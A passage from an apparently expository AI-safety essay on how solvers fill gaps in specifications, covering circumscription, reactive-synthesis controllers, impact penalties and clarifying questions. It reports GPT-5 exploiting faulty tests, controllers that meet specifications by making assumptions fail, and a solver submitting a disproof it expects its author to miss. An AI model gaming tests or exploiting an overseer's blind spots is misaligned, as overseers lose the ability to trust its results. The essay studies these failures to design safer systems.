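For each kind of program, the better of the two rankings came fairly close to the full calculation, trailing it by at most 13 points. But the better ranking was different each time, so a designer would have had to test both to know which to use. The literal synthesizer's lowest figures slightly understate its performance, because people who used a pragmatic robot stopped as soon as it interpreted them correctly. Their sessions therefore contain few examples, and a replayed user cannot add more. The rankings took about as long to run as the literal synthesizer and were more than 100 times faster than the full calculation.

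### Whether a solver with such a table is blind

The ranking of the four patterns mostly favours those that match few strings, and it relies on only one assumption about people, that they choose informative examples. The ranking is the same for every user and contains nothing about any particular one, so the solver can't use it to fit an answer to a particular auditor. Arbital's definition of a behaviorist genie allows an approved class of models of minds, and a finished table that designers can inspect line by line seems easy to approve. A solver that used only this table would still lack most of the kinds of information about people that mattered to Kumar and Garrabrant.

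But a table that contains so little about people fills gaps well only when its one assumption is true. In the list task, the same scoring gives *any ordered list* a score of 2, because it fits only the short statement, and *the input in order* a score of 0.67, because it fits both the short statement and the full one. *Any ordered list* therefore ranks higher by three to one, and an empty list would be acceptable, just as it was under the full calculation. If 99% of authors want the input in order, multiplying each score by the share of authors who want that meaning reverses the result, to 33 to one in favour of keeping the items. But someone has to find out that share, which is a fact about people.

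A useful table for written specifications would therefore contain information about what people want, but only of a very limited kind, with nothing about how they think.

Listing the possibilities in advance is the larger difficulty. It is feasible for 3,500 regular expressions but not for every reading of a request for a transit system. A neural network can score unlisted programs, but designers can't read it line by line. If they also keep training it on which answers authors accept, it will gradually become a model of approval, which Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to keep out.

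### Learning how authors err

A solver cannot tell from frequencies alone when a particular author has made a mistake, and it cannot easily learn to tell from what authors write. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2020), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah described an attempt to learn, from behaviour alone, both what someone wants and how they plan. Without extra information, the method found a combination of aims and planning that reproduced the behaviour, but the aims were more or less arbitrary. A system that pursued them earned about zero reward on average, as it would have with random aims.

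The list task has the same problem. The short statement is worded the same whether its author wants any ordered list or has forgotten a clause, so no number of similar texts would show how often people forget.

Corrections would help a solver fill gaps, because they show what an author meant as well as what they wrote. Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* have fixed faulty statements, and each fix pairs a mistake with its repair. A solver could learn from these pairs that people often forget to exclude small cases, without learning anything about their politics or vanity.

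### How much a system models people, and whether anyone can tell

In *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*, an edited conversation published by Bensinger (2021), Shah and Garrabrant disagree about what makes human modelling dangerous.

Shah argues that a system always needs some information about human preferences to do something people like. We can count this information in bits, where each bit is a yes-or-no fact about the desired behaviour that halves the number of possible behaviours. Picking one behaviour out of a million takes about 20 such facts. A system that does detailed, useful work must have many more, wherever they came from.

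Shah therefore prefers to think of human modelling as a scale from 0 to 10. He thinks a system's place on it depends mainly on its task, and much less on who or what supplies its training feedback. Physics is near the bottom and marketing near the top. He favours steering AI towards tasks like physics, but expects systems that do not model people to struggle with many useful tasks.

Counting bits treats all facts about preferences alike, which weakens it as an argument about danger. A solver could learn twenty facts about the span and load of the bridge a town wants and be no closer to predicting how an inspector will react.

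Garrabrant's concern is that overseers inspecting a system that models people would struggle to tell whether it was being manipulative, not that such a system is likely to become manipulative by itself. He thought that with 20 years of effort, people might learn to distinguish a system's thoughts about physics from its thoughts about people. But he saw no hope of distinguishing a system that was trying to manipulate someone from one that was modelling them for legitimate reasons. In practice, overseers would then have to rule out all thinking about people, even though most of it is harmless.

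Ben Green's problem about sums of two sets illustrates Garrabrant's worry. The first Lean version omitted the requirement that N be large. Suppose a solver's internal reasoning includes the thought "the author did not consider N = 1". That thought could lead the solver to add the missing condition, or equally to submit a disproof that works only at N = 1, expecting the author not to notice. An overseer who saw the thought could not tell which the solver would do. A stored rule that N is large could not serve both purposes, because it does not mention the author. So by Garrabrant's standard, the important distinction is between tables fixed in advance and live reasoning about what an author knew or overlooked.

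Shah agreed that oversight gets harder as a task gets closer to manipulation, but he was much more optimistic that it would be good enough. During the conversation, he came to think that overseers who judge how a system reasons inevitably teach it something about themselves, while feedback on results alone can contain little information about people. He guessed that judging reasoning could multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, a number he admitted he had made up, but would make almost no difference to a marketing system.

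The same distinction applies to filling gaps. A solver that trains only against a proof checker gets almost no information about people from the checker's verdicts. But if authors correct the solver whenever it misreads them, each correction gives it a little information about them.

A reader of the conversation, annxhe, suggested a compromise in which a system would have unlimited physical ability but a deliberately narrow understanding of people, perhaps that of a five-year-old. The suggestion includes no method for enforcing the limit. Children also start to use loopholes at about five, so the limit might have to be lower.

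Any such limit would have to last. Shah thought a science-only system would be the safer choice if it were somewhat more capable than people, but much more frightening if it were vastly more capable. If it had its own goals, it might seek more resources, which would give it a reason to learn about the people around it, and it could do so quickly. Garrabrant did not want to rely on such systems forever either.

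### What the task gives away

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that even tasks seemingly unrelated to people reveal a little about where they came from. A brief for a transit system might specify step height, seat width and a peak in demand at eight in the morning, from which a solver could work out roughly how big the passengers are and when they start work. Abstract puzzles also contain clues about their designers.

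In *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, Milli (2022) models many kinds of human behaviour as choices that are roughly rational given what the person wants. On that approach, someone's choice to pose this problem rather than another is also evidence about their aims.

One puzzle reveals very little about its author, but a thousand design briefs from the same company might reveal its budget, its habits and the mistakes its engineers tend to miss. Removing all of this information would also remove clues that help fill gaps. The input (3, 1, 2) in the list task was one such clue, because it was good evidence that the author wanted their own items back.

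A task can contain information about people without the solver forming a model of them. If a checker alone decides whether an answer succeeds, the solver gains nothing by working out why demand peaks at eight. But a charitable solver does better the more it can work out about the task's author, so rewarding charity gives a system an incentive to extract the information about people that its tasks contain.

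Training data is probably a much bigger source of human modelling. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that the system proposed by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio would be hard to train without human data, and that training on human data would bring back a model that can play a malicious character. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest training in computer-generated virtual environments instead of on human text and video. Shah accepted AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as proof that some excellent science needs no human modelling. But he would bet against the approach for scientific reasoning in general, because learning from people how to reason is so much easier than working it out from scratch. The systems that answered Erdős problems are consistent with his bet, since the language models behind them learned from human writing.

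### Christiano's objection

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano doubts that building AI that does not model people is worth the lost usefulness. In a comment on Arbital's article about behaviorist genies, he called the idea too improbable to deserve attention until more urgent work runs out. He said he would be shocked if people gave up so much usefulness for safety. He thought this would require extraordinary coordination and the failure of every reasonable approach to controlling AI.

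He also doubts that blindness to people makes an AI much easier to control. He finds it hard to imagine developers who can more or less control an AI until it starts thinking about people. Such an AI would have a "super scary bug", and he expects the underlying fault to cause trouble in some other way.

The objection that avoiding human models makes a system less useful depends on how strict the restriction is. A system without even a list of conventions would be nearly useless for many tasks, but one with good tables of conventions might lose much less. Competition would still favour systems with no restriction, and nothing in Kumar and Garrabrant's argument removes that pressure.

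The risk-from-bugs argument is a partial answer on control. Kumar and Garrabrant expect that developers will make mistakes without noticing, and want those mistakes to do less damage. They do not propose running a system they know is faulty. Partial control also looks easier to imagine now than Christiano suggests. GPT-5 exploited faulty tests until an added instruction nearly stopped it. Its developers had not solved the problem, but they had not lost control of the model either. If a partly controlled system can't predict what its users will overlook, its failures should be easier to spot. Christiano's point is harder to answer for a system far more capable than its overseers, because a serious fault could do great damage even if the system modeled only physics and not people.

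### Gaps that need more than a table

Many of the gaps in the earlier examples can be filled with only conventions or a ranking of common requests. A list of definitions settles which convolution a problem refers to, a rule about large N fixes Green's problem, and the ranking restores the permutation condition. Erdős problem 75 also required a search of Erdős's other papers.

Tables do worse when authors want different things. A fixed ranking gives everyone who writes the same specification the same answer, so it can satisfy at most those who hold the most common reading. If 95% of people who ask for a sorted list want to keep duplicates, the other 5% get the wrong list. That error rate may be acceptable for one gap, but with ten independent gaps of this kind, only about 60% of authors would get everything they wanted.

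Designers could refine the table, for instance by dropping duplicates when the numbers are prices in a shop catalogue. Each refinement uses another fact about who is asking and why, so enough refinements would turn the table into a model of particular authors. Even such a model would not be enough for problem 124, because Erdős's surviving papers do not show which of the two accounts of his intention is correct.

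New situations are a different problem, because a table made in advance has no entry for what nobody foresaw. The designer in Lavaland never considered lava, and someone who orders a beam may not have considered a new material that gives off poisonous fumes. This is a serious limitation, because inventing new things is one of the main reasons to want a human-blind AI. But filling this gap requires knowing what harms people, much of which concerns physical facts about lungs and temperatures, and does not obviously require knowing how to persuade them.

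The hardest case is an author who learns what they want only by seeing a result. To fill that gap in advance, a solver has to predict how the author will react to designs the author has not seen. The solver could use the same predictions to choose a design for its effect on the author, and an audit by that author would then be weak evidence that the design is good.

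## Default rules that leave unmentioned things unchanged

A ranking of common requests contains a little information about people, but an older family of rules fills gaps without even that much. A *default rule* is set before the task arrives and determines what to do where the specification leaves a gap. A *conservative default* favours leaving things unchanged, refusing or asking over guessing. The simplest one leaves anything the specification does not mention as it was.

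### The frame problem

Logicians needed this rule to answer very easy questions. Lifschitz, in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, gives an example. Alice is in a room and Bob is not, and then Bob enters. With the subscripts 0 and 1 for before and after, the facts are:

- In₀(Alice), not In₀(Bob), Enter(Bob)
- for every person x, if Enter(x) then In₁(x)

These facts imply that Bob is in the room afterwards, but not that Alice is, because they don't rule out her vanishing as Bob comes in. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, two early AI researchers, described this *frame problem* in 1969. While trying to prove that one person could telephone another, they had to add the assumption that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

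Writing out everything that each action leaves unchanged is possible but tedious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains that M actions and N properties need almost M × N such statements, so 100 actions and 1,000 properties would need nearly 100,000. The *common sense law of inertia* replaces them all with the single assumption that an action does not change a property unless there is evidence that it does. Ordinary logic can't express this, because a rule with exceptions must allow new facts to cancel old conclusions, and ordinary logic doesn't.

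McCarthy, in *Circumscription*, proposed a remedy in 1980. Circumscription assumes that the things which must have a property, given the facts, are the only things that have it. Write F(P) for the facts about a property P. For any other property Q, the rule is:

if F(Q) holds and every Q is a P, then every P is a Q.

Suppose the facts are that A, B and C are blocks. Let P be "is a block" and Q be "is A, B or C". Q fits the facts, and everything that satisfies Q also satisfies P, so A, B and C are the only blocks. If someone adds that D is a block, that conclusion no longer follows.

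McCarthy later applied the same rule to exceptions in the frame problem. A fact persists through an event unless the event is *abnormal* for that fact, and circumscription allows only the abnormalities that the given facts imply. The given facts imply no abnormality for Alice's location, so she stays in the room.

McCarthy's 1980 paper also describes someone who behaves much like a literal solver. In an old puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that seats two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. This person suggests walking to a bridge, since the puzzle doesn't say there isn't one, and then suggests a helicopter. Circumscription rules out both, because no stated fact requires them to exist. It would also rule out the oars, so McCarthy adds a piece of common knowledge about boats, which is that they work unless something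 prevents it. Circumscription then assumes that nothing does. McCarthy says this reasoning is safe in a puzzle but only a conjecture at a real river.

We can easily treat the list task the same way by regarding the output as a changed version of the input and describing a list by two properties, the order of its items and how many times each number appears. The specification mentions only the order, so the counts stay the same. For (3, 1, 2) the answer is (1, 2, 3), and for (3, 1, 3) it is (1, 3, 3). The empty list fails because it changes how many times every number appears. To apply the rule "change only the order", a solver doesn't need to know what people usually want from a list or how often they forget a clause.

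### Two ways to change as little as possible

"As little change as possible" can have more than one reading. Hanks and McDermott showed this in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (1986) with the story now known as the Yale shooting problem. Someone (Fred, in Lifschitz's retelling) is alive when a gun is loaded. Some time passes, and the gun is fired at him. Under the axioms, loading makes the gun loaded, shooting someone with a loaded gun kills them, and facts persist unless something is abnormal. No axiom connects waiting with any change.

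| | Intended outcome | Unintended outcome |
|---|---|---|
| After loading | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun not loaded |
| After shooting | Fred dead | Fred alive |
| The one abnormality | Fred stops being alive when shot | The gun stops being loaded during the wait |

Each outcome contains one abnormality, and neither is possible without it. Circumscription allows only conclusions that are true in both outcomes, so it does not determine whether Fred survives. Hanks and McDermott got the same result in two other logics of the time.

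The second outcome comes from reasoning backwards. People normally stay alive, so we assume that Fred survives the shot. The gun must then have become unloaded during the wait.

Yoav Shoham proposed assuming normality in order of time, so that exceptions happen as late as possible. The gun then stays loaded while everyone waits, and Fred dies. Hanks and McDermott accepted that this gives the right result, but objected that the result now depended entirely on the preference for late exceptions, and that people had to find and justify that preference separately for each kind of problem. The preference would also be wrong in some stories. If several years passed before the shot, a sensible person might well suppose that the gun was no longer loaded.

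Other researchers listed, for each fact, the only actions that can change it. In the first example, if someone was outside and is now inside, they must have entered. For the gun, the list would contain shooting and unloading but not waiting.

Raymond Reiter had proposed a third answer in 1980. His *frame default* lets a solver conclude that a fact is still true after an action if it was true before and nothing contradicts it. Lifschitz points out that Hanks and McDermott had tested a different default, one about abnormality, and that researchers later got Reiter's to work by writing the effects of actions as one-way rules. Such a rule lets the solver infer "Fred is dead" from "the gun is loaded and someone fires it", but not "the gun was empty" from "Fred is alive". Without that backward inference, the unintended outcome disappears. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the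 technical frame problem is now more or less solved.

All three answers add information about time, guns or the form of rules, but not about the person who wrote the axioms. Yet Hanks and McDermott could tell which outcome was absurd only because they knew what they had meant by the axioms. Whoever chooses the rule has to know what was meant, though a solver can then apply the rule without that knowledge.

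### Lists of what a procedure may alter

Program verification, in which software tries to prove that a program meets its specification, has long used a version of inertia. In Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, an author can add the clause "modifies a" to let a procedure alter the array a. The verifier rejects the procedure if it might alter any other existing data, so the rest of the program can rely on that data staying the same. Without the clause, the procedure is not allowed to alter any existing data. An author who forgets it therefore gets a rejected program instead of unexpected damage that might go unnoticed.

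The "modifies" clause protects what surrounds the array but not the array's contents, so it is of limited help with the list task. A procedure that may change the array a and must leave it in order can still overwrite it with 1, 2, 3 and so on, like the loop on the University of Washington slide. A procedure that builds a new list can change nothing that already exists and return an empty list. "Change only the order" works better here because it distinguishes the array's order, which may change, from its contents, which may not.

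### Controllers that make their own assumptions fail

Inertia keeps facts the same, but sometimes another party's ability to act needs protecting. Engineers met this problem in *reactive synthesis*, the automatic construction of a controller that keeps responding to its surroundings. The specification's *assumptions* describe how the surroundings behave, and its *guarantees* describe what the controller must achieve if the assumptions hold. A controller can therefore satisfy the specification by making an assumption fail.

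Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this to a football coach who promises to win a match provided none of the players gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by injuring a player near the end. They also give a small formal case:

1. The assumption is that a client makes requests forever, but never repeats a request before receiving a grant.
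2. The guarantee is that the controller grants each request at the next step.
3. The controller never grants anything.
4. After its first request, the client must either stop asking or ask again too early. Both break the assumption, so the controller has satisfied its specification.

The problem is how the standard method ranks outcomes. Bloem and colleagues contrast this ranking with a cooperative one, in which only the order of the scores matters.

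| Assumption | Guarantee | Standard score | Cooperative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| holds | holds | 1 | 1 |
| fails | holds | 1 | 0.75 |
| holds | fails | 0 | 0.25 |
| fails | fails | 1 | 0 |

Under the standard ranking, a controller that ruins everything does as well as one that does its job. A partial repair was already in use for GR(1), a common class of specifications. It requires the controller to keep its step-by-step guarantees for as long as the client keeps its step-by-step assumptions. This stops the trick above, because the controller breaks a guarantee one step after the first request, before the client has broken an assumption. But if the guarantee is only that a grant will come eventually, the controller doesn't clearly break it at any step, and the trick works again.

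Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, found that an ordinary tool behaved this way in a maze with three columns and two rows. Two robots share the maze and can move between rows only through the middle column. The controlled robot must keep returning to the upper left and lower right corners. The specification assumes that the other robot will keep returning to the lower left and upper right. A good controller waits for the other robot to pass and then sends its own robot through. The tool's controller waited for the other robot to move up, then moved its own robot into the lower left corner and kept it there forever. The other robot could never reach that corner again, so the assumption failed. If the other robot hesitated at the start, the controller parked its robot in the middle passage instead.

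Majumdar and colleagues ran the standard method on five sizes of maze, and it blocked the other robot every time. Blocking was also much simpler. In a maze with 20 rows, the blocking controller had 64 internal states and took 21 seconds to compute, while one that did not block the other robot had 5,799 states and took 201 seconds. A search that stops at the simplest solution would also choose blocking, for the same reason.

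Their repair adds one requirement, called *non-conflictingness*. Whatever has happened so far, the controller must leave the other robot some way to meet its assumptions, though that robot may choose not to. This is a condition on the available futures, so looking at a single run is not enough to check it. Their algorithm finds such a controller if one exists, and in the worst case the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of positions, as with the standard method.

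Bloem and two co-authors proposed another repair in 2015. It first looks for a controller that enforces both the assumptions and the guarantees. If none exists, it accepts one that relies on more cooperation from the surroundings. In *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert build "kind" controllers, which never stop the surroundings from meeting an assumption.

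Engineers can also look for the fault in the specification. *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications* (Maoz and Ringert, 2016) studies how to classify specifications that leave this loophole open. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) describes a tool that finds the positions from which a controller can force an assumption to fail. It adds that in some applications the specification's author may want the controller to be able to do this, for example when the surroundings have done something that should be impossible.

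None of these repairs uses any knowledge of the author. They rely on the assumptions the author wrote down and on a fair general rule that a controller should not make those assumptions false. They don't protect anything the author left out, such as a cat asleep in the maze.

Majumdar and colleagues also note that their controller leaves the other robot *some* way to reach its goal, but the robot may be unable to use it. For example, if the robot has to return to the lower left to recharge before continuing to the upper right, a controller that leaves only the direct path open will still block the robot.

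### Keeping options open

To protect things that nobody wrote down, AI safety researchers have tried subtracting an *impact penalty* from a robot's reward whenever an action changes too much of what is possible afterwards.

One version, from *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), measures how much an action reduces the robot's ability to reach other states of the world. In the simplest case, a state's reachability is the robot's best possible chance of ever getting there. The penalty is the average loss of reachability across those states, compared with waiting.

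In a room of three by three cells, a robot starts in the middle of the left side and must get to the middle of the right side. A vase stands in the centre. The straight route takes two moves and breaks the vase, while going round it takes four. The robot can be in any of eight cells while the vase is intact and any of nine once it is broken, which makes 17 states. It can reach all 17 at the start but only nine after breaking the vase, a loss of 8/17.

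If the robot loses one point per move and the penalty has a weight of 6, the straight route loses it 2 + 6 × 8/17, or about 4.8 points. Going round loses it 4 points for moves and adds no penalty, because it closes off nothing. The robot therefore goes round, although its task didn't mention the vase.

*Attainable utility preservation*, from *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), measures how well the robot could still pursue other goals. Designers give it several *auxiliary rewards*, which it doesn't try to maximise. In the form that *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) sets out, the robot's adjusted reward for taking action *a* in state *s* is

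R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, a₀).

R is the reward that the designer wrote. Qᵢ is the most the robot could still earn from auxiliary reward *i* after the action, with later earnings counting for less. The baseline action a₀ is usually to do nothing, and λ sets how cautious the robot is. The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses, so it also penalises a robot for acquiring far more power than it needs.

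The auxiliary rewards don't have to reflect what anyone wants. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which includes this work, reports that randomly generated rewards still produced cautious and effective behaviour on a range of small gridworlds. The results also compared well with a method that preserves reachability.

The room with the vase suggests why random rewards can work. Suppose each reward function gives every state a random score, and the total reward the robot can get depends mainly on the best state it can reach and stay in. The vase is intact in that state with probability 8/17, and in those cases breaking the vase would put the state out of reach and lower the total. With ten such reward functions, the chance that breaking the vase lowers none of the totals is (9/17)¹⁰, or about 0.2%.

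This is promising for human-blind AI because it offers some protection in situations that nobody foresaw. A table of common requests has no entry for lava in Lavaland. But if lava destroys the robot, driving into it leaves the robot unable to earn nearly any of the auxiliary rewards, so the penalty keeps it out without any information about the designer.

### Who decides what counts as a change

Whether a change is small depends on how you describe the thing being changed. In the list task, "change only the order" gives the right answer because someone chose to describe a list by its order and contents. Other descriptions are just as exact. The table shows the ordered outputs that need the fewest changes from (3, 1, 2), with at least one change in each case.

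| What counts as one change | Least-changed ordered output | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Moving one item | (1, 2, 3) | 1 |
| Deleting one item | (1, 2) | 1 |
| Replacing the number in one position | (1, 1, 2), (0, 1, 2) and others | 1 |

It is natural to represent a list in a computer by position. If changes are counted by position, the intended answer is the worst of these, because it changes the number in all three positions.

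The philosopher Jerry Fodor made the same point about the physical world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts his definition of a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while Fodor's fridge is on. Switching the fridge off then changes a property of every particle in the universe. The definition is silly but precise, and there is no purely logical reason to exclude it, so the law of inertia is sound only for the right list of properties.

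Impact penalties have the same weakness. Suppose the designers of the room add one more fact to the robot's description of the world: whether a layer of dust on the top and bottom rows has footprints in it. Going round the vase now leaves a permanent mark. The robot can reach 21 states from the start. Breaking the vase makes nine of them unreachable, and marking the dust makes four unreachable.

| What the description includes | Cost of the straight route | Cost of going round |
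|---|---|---|
| The vase | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| The vase and the dust | 4.6 | 5.1 |

With the same penalty weight, the robot now breaks the vase to spare the dust and save two moves. Only the designers' choice of what to record has changed. A larger weight (above 8.4 here) would save the vase again, but the designers could notice the problem only if they knew that the vase mattered more than the dust.

The choice of baseline matters too. If the penalty compares the world with how it was at the start, a robot in a room with a glass of iced water has a reason to stop the ice from melting. Comparing the world with how it would be if the robot had done nothing since the start avoids this, but can give the robot a reason to undo its own work. If its task is to catch a falling glass that would otherwise have broken, the intact glass counts as a change. After collecting its reward for the catch, the robot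 can reduce a penalty on all differences by dropping the glass.

A *stepwise* baseline compares each action only with waiting from that moment on. It solves both problems, but it gives the robot no reason to prevent later damage from its own earlier actions. If the robot has lit a candle under a curtain, the baseline now includes the fire, so the robot earns no credit for preventing it by putting the candle out.

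People have to choose the properties, the baseline and the weight. They can do so before any task arrives, so the solver still needs no model of the author, and a list of protected properties gives it little more information about people than a list of conventions does. The hard part is writing a good list. A robot with a short list may damage something that nobody thought to include, but if the list is very long, almost every action changes thousands of things on it, and the penalty has to distinguish changes that matter, such as a broken vase, from those that don't, such as moved dust.

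### Nothing to preserve, and changes the author wanted

All these rules need something to compare the result with, and a task that asks for a new thing often doesn't provide it. The two-line answer to Erdős problem 728 and the difficult theorem that mathematicians wanted both leave the world almost unchanged, so a preference for small changes can't be used to choose between them. An impact penalty would not supply the problem's missing limit, but it could still be useful during the work, for instance by discouraging a solver from taking over other computers to search for a proof.

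To find a new molecule, designers could give a starting point, such as an approved drug, and ask for the smallest change that makes it bind to a different protein. The result would probably keep some qualities that nobody listed, like being reasonably safe to swallow. But small changes to a molecule can have large effects in the body. For example, a drug's mirror image can act quite differently from the drug, even though a description that lists only atoms and bonds would be the same for both. A starting point also helps less the further the wanted molecule is from anything known.

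Finally, the rule may prevent a change that the author wants. Someone who wants a sorted list of prices without duplicates, but forgets to mention the duplicates, will get all of them back. This error is easy to see and correct, unlike many wrong guesses.

Impact penalties are harder to apply to large projects. A city that orders a new transit system wants people to move house, open shops near the stations and sell their cars, but it is unlikely to list all of these changes. An impact penalty would count each unlisted change as a side effect. With a high enough λ, the best plan is to build nothing, because doing nothing never incurs a penalty.

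*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* treats writing a reward as a game with many rounds, in which the designer watches the result and tries again, so the main requirement is that an early mistake doesn't make later corrections useless. This suits an author who learns what they want only by seeing a result, since the solver doesn't have to predict their reaction. But someone still has to set the penalty weight λ so that the robot does enough for the designer to learn from the result.

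*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* replaces the fixed λ with one that adjusts as the system runs. It also allows other scores in place of the Q-values, and it guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Adjusting λ requires labels for which outcomes were undesirable. If people supply those labels, the system could learn from them what people approve of, as it could from authors' corrections.

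## Default rules that refuse or ask when readings disagree

A rule that leaves unmentioned things unchanged commits a solver to one reading of a task, even if the author had another in mind. A different family of conservative defaults keeps several readings open for as long as possible. In its simplest form, the rule has four steps:

1. List the readings that the author might have in mind.
2. Look for a solution that satisfies every reading on the list.
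3. If there is one, return it.
4. If there is none, refuse or ask the author a question.

The table applies this to the list task with the input (3, 1, 1).

| Output | In order | In order, same distinct numbers | In order, same numbers and counts | In order, each distinct number once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty list | yes | no | no | no |
| (1, 3) | yes | yes | no | yes |
| (1, 1, 3) | yes | yes | yes | no |
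| (1, 3, 3) | yes | yes | no | no |

Suppose the solver's list contains only the readings in the first three columns. Each adds a condition to the one before, so anything that satisfies the strictest also satisfies the others. The solver can return (1, 1, 3) without knowing which reading the author meant. If someone adds "each distinct number once" to the list, the new reading forbids the two 1s that another requires. No output then satisfies all four, so the solver has to stop.

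A solver that stops when readings disagree doesn't have to stop for every input. For (3, 1, 2), the output (1, 2, 3) satisfies all four readings. If the task is to write a program, the program could sort any list without repeats and report a problem for any list with repeats. With lists of five numbers drawn at random from 1 to 100, it would refuse about one in ten.

Requiring an answer to work on every reading can lead to a worse answer or none. A specification for a beam might leave unclear whether the stated load includes the beam's own weight. A beam that can hold the stated load plus its own weight is safe on both readings, but heavier than necessary if the stated load already includes that weight. In mathematics, one theorem covered both likely repairs of Erdős problem 728, but a solver that had to settle both readings of problem 124 would have returned nothing, although it had a correct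 proof for one.

### Choosing a question

When no answer suits every reading, the solver can ask about a specific case instead of asking the author to rewrite the specification. Jha, Gulwani and colleagues (2010), in *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis*, do this for short programs without loops, which they assemble from a fixed set of components. The method relies on a *distinguishing input*, an input for which two programs that fit everything known so far give different outputs:

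1. Find a program that fits all the examples so far.
2. Search for a second program that also fits them, together with an input on which the two differ.
3. If the search succeeds, ask for the right output on that input, add it to the examples and go back to step 1.
4. If it fails, every program that fits the examples behaves in the same way, so return the one already found.

In the list task, the components might allow two programs, one that sorts and one that sorts and then drops repeats. The example (3, 1, 2) fits both. The input (1, 1) distinguishes them, because one program returns it unchanged and the other shortens it to (1), so the solver asks what (1, 1) should become. It finds that question by searching through programs, without any knowledge of people. Jha and colleagues also use the method to untangle malware whose code someone has deliberately made hard to read. In that case no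 person has to answer the solver's questions, because running the malware gives the right output for any input.

Searching for distinguishing inputs by logic alone is impractical for ordinary programs in a language such as Python. In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) instead have a language model write many candidate programs and tests. Their system, TiCoder, runs every test on every program and shows the user the test that divides the remaining programs most evenly. A test's score is the size of the smaller group divided by the size of the larger, so a test that 50 programs pass and 50 fail scores 1, and a 90–10 split scores 0.11. The user says whether the test should pass, and TiCoder discards the programs whose results don't match the answer.

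One request in the TiCoder paper is for a function that returns true if a text "contains sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". TiCoder might ask the user whether "aa_bb_cc" should return true. If the user wants exactly two sequences, they answer no, and TiCoder removes every program that returns true for that text.

### How well people answer

Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder with 15 programmers, six from industry and nine from universities. Each programmer did three tasks, using a different assistant for each. Each task was to identify the correct program among five suggestions, four of which contained bugs. One assistant showed all five. The other two first asked two questions and removed any programs that the answers ruled out.

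| | No questions | "Should this test pass?" | "What should the output be?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks done correctly | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time (seconds) | 328 | 284 | 254 |
| Reported mental load (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The only statistically significant gain in correctness was from 40% to 84%. The differences in time were not significant, but the questions don't seem to have slowed people down, and both kinds of question significantly reduced the load people reported.

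The two kinds of question produced different mistakes. One task was to find the smallest whole number, counting from 0, that is missing from a sorted list. For the list (1, 2, 4, 6) the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed output agreed with it, but half of those who had to supply it themselves said 3. After a wrong answer, TiCoder removes every correct program. If a user answers each question correctly 95% of the time, the chance of answering five questions without a mistake is 77%. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore consider it essential that users can skip a question.

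The participants also had an easier job than most authors, because the researchers gave them a description of what the program should do and answered their questions about it. They had to apply someone else's intention to a few cases. The study therefore shows that questions help people check programs against a known intention, but it gives less evidence about authors who have not yet decided what they want.

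In a larger test, a hidden reference program stood in for the user and always answered correctly. On 427 short Python tasks, the first suggestion from GPT-4-32k was right 67% of the time. One pass-or-fail question raised this to 82%, and five raised it to 84%. Most of the benefit came from the first question, which is useful to know even though the models are old and newer ones would start much higher. Fakhoury and colleagues describe these figures as an upper bound on what real users could achieve.

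Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, returns to TiCoder as a starting point for checking code that AI agents write with little human review. He notes that TiCoder has to sample many plausible programs to find where they disagree, which takes a lot of computation for large pieces of code. He wants ways to rank questions by how many bugs the answers would prevent, without first listing all the candidate programs.

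### How many refusals a solver needs

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) gives guarantees for a learner that may say "I don't know" but fails the whole run if it gives a single wrong answer. Inputs arrive one at a time, in the order that is hardest for the learner. Whenever it says "I don't know", it then sees the right answer.

If there are finitely many hypotheses and the answers contain no errors, the learner can keep every hypothesis that fits what it has seen. When they all give the same answer for a new input, it outputs that answer. When they differ, it outputs "I don't know" and then discards those that turn out to be wrong. Every refusal removes at least one hypothesis, so a learner with N hypotheses refuses at most N − 1 times.

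Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar that has one troublemaker and one peacemaker among its regulars. A fight breaks out whenever the troublemaker is there and the peacemaker is not. With ten regulars, there are 1,024 possible groups of customers but only 90 ways to assign the two roles. The owner therefore has to say "I don't know" at most 89 times before he can predict whether there will be a fight on any evening.

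A solver can treat readings as hypotheses. If the only two candidates are "keep every item" and "keep each distinct number once", the author's answer to one question about a list with repeats settles which is meant, and the solver never has to ask again.

Some easy problems become very hard under these rules. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum) gives the example of a class of tasks where one string of n binary digits is special and the rest are not. A learner that always guesses "not special" makes one mistake and then knows the answer, but a learner that must never be wrong may have to refuse 2^n − 1 times, which is over a million for n = 20.

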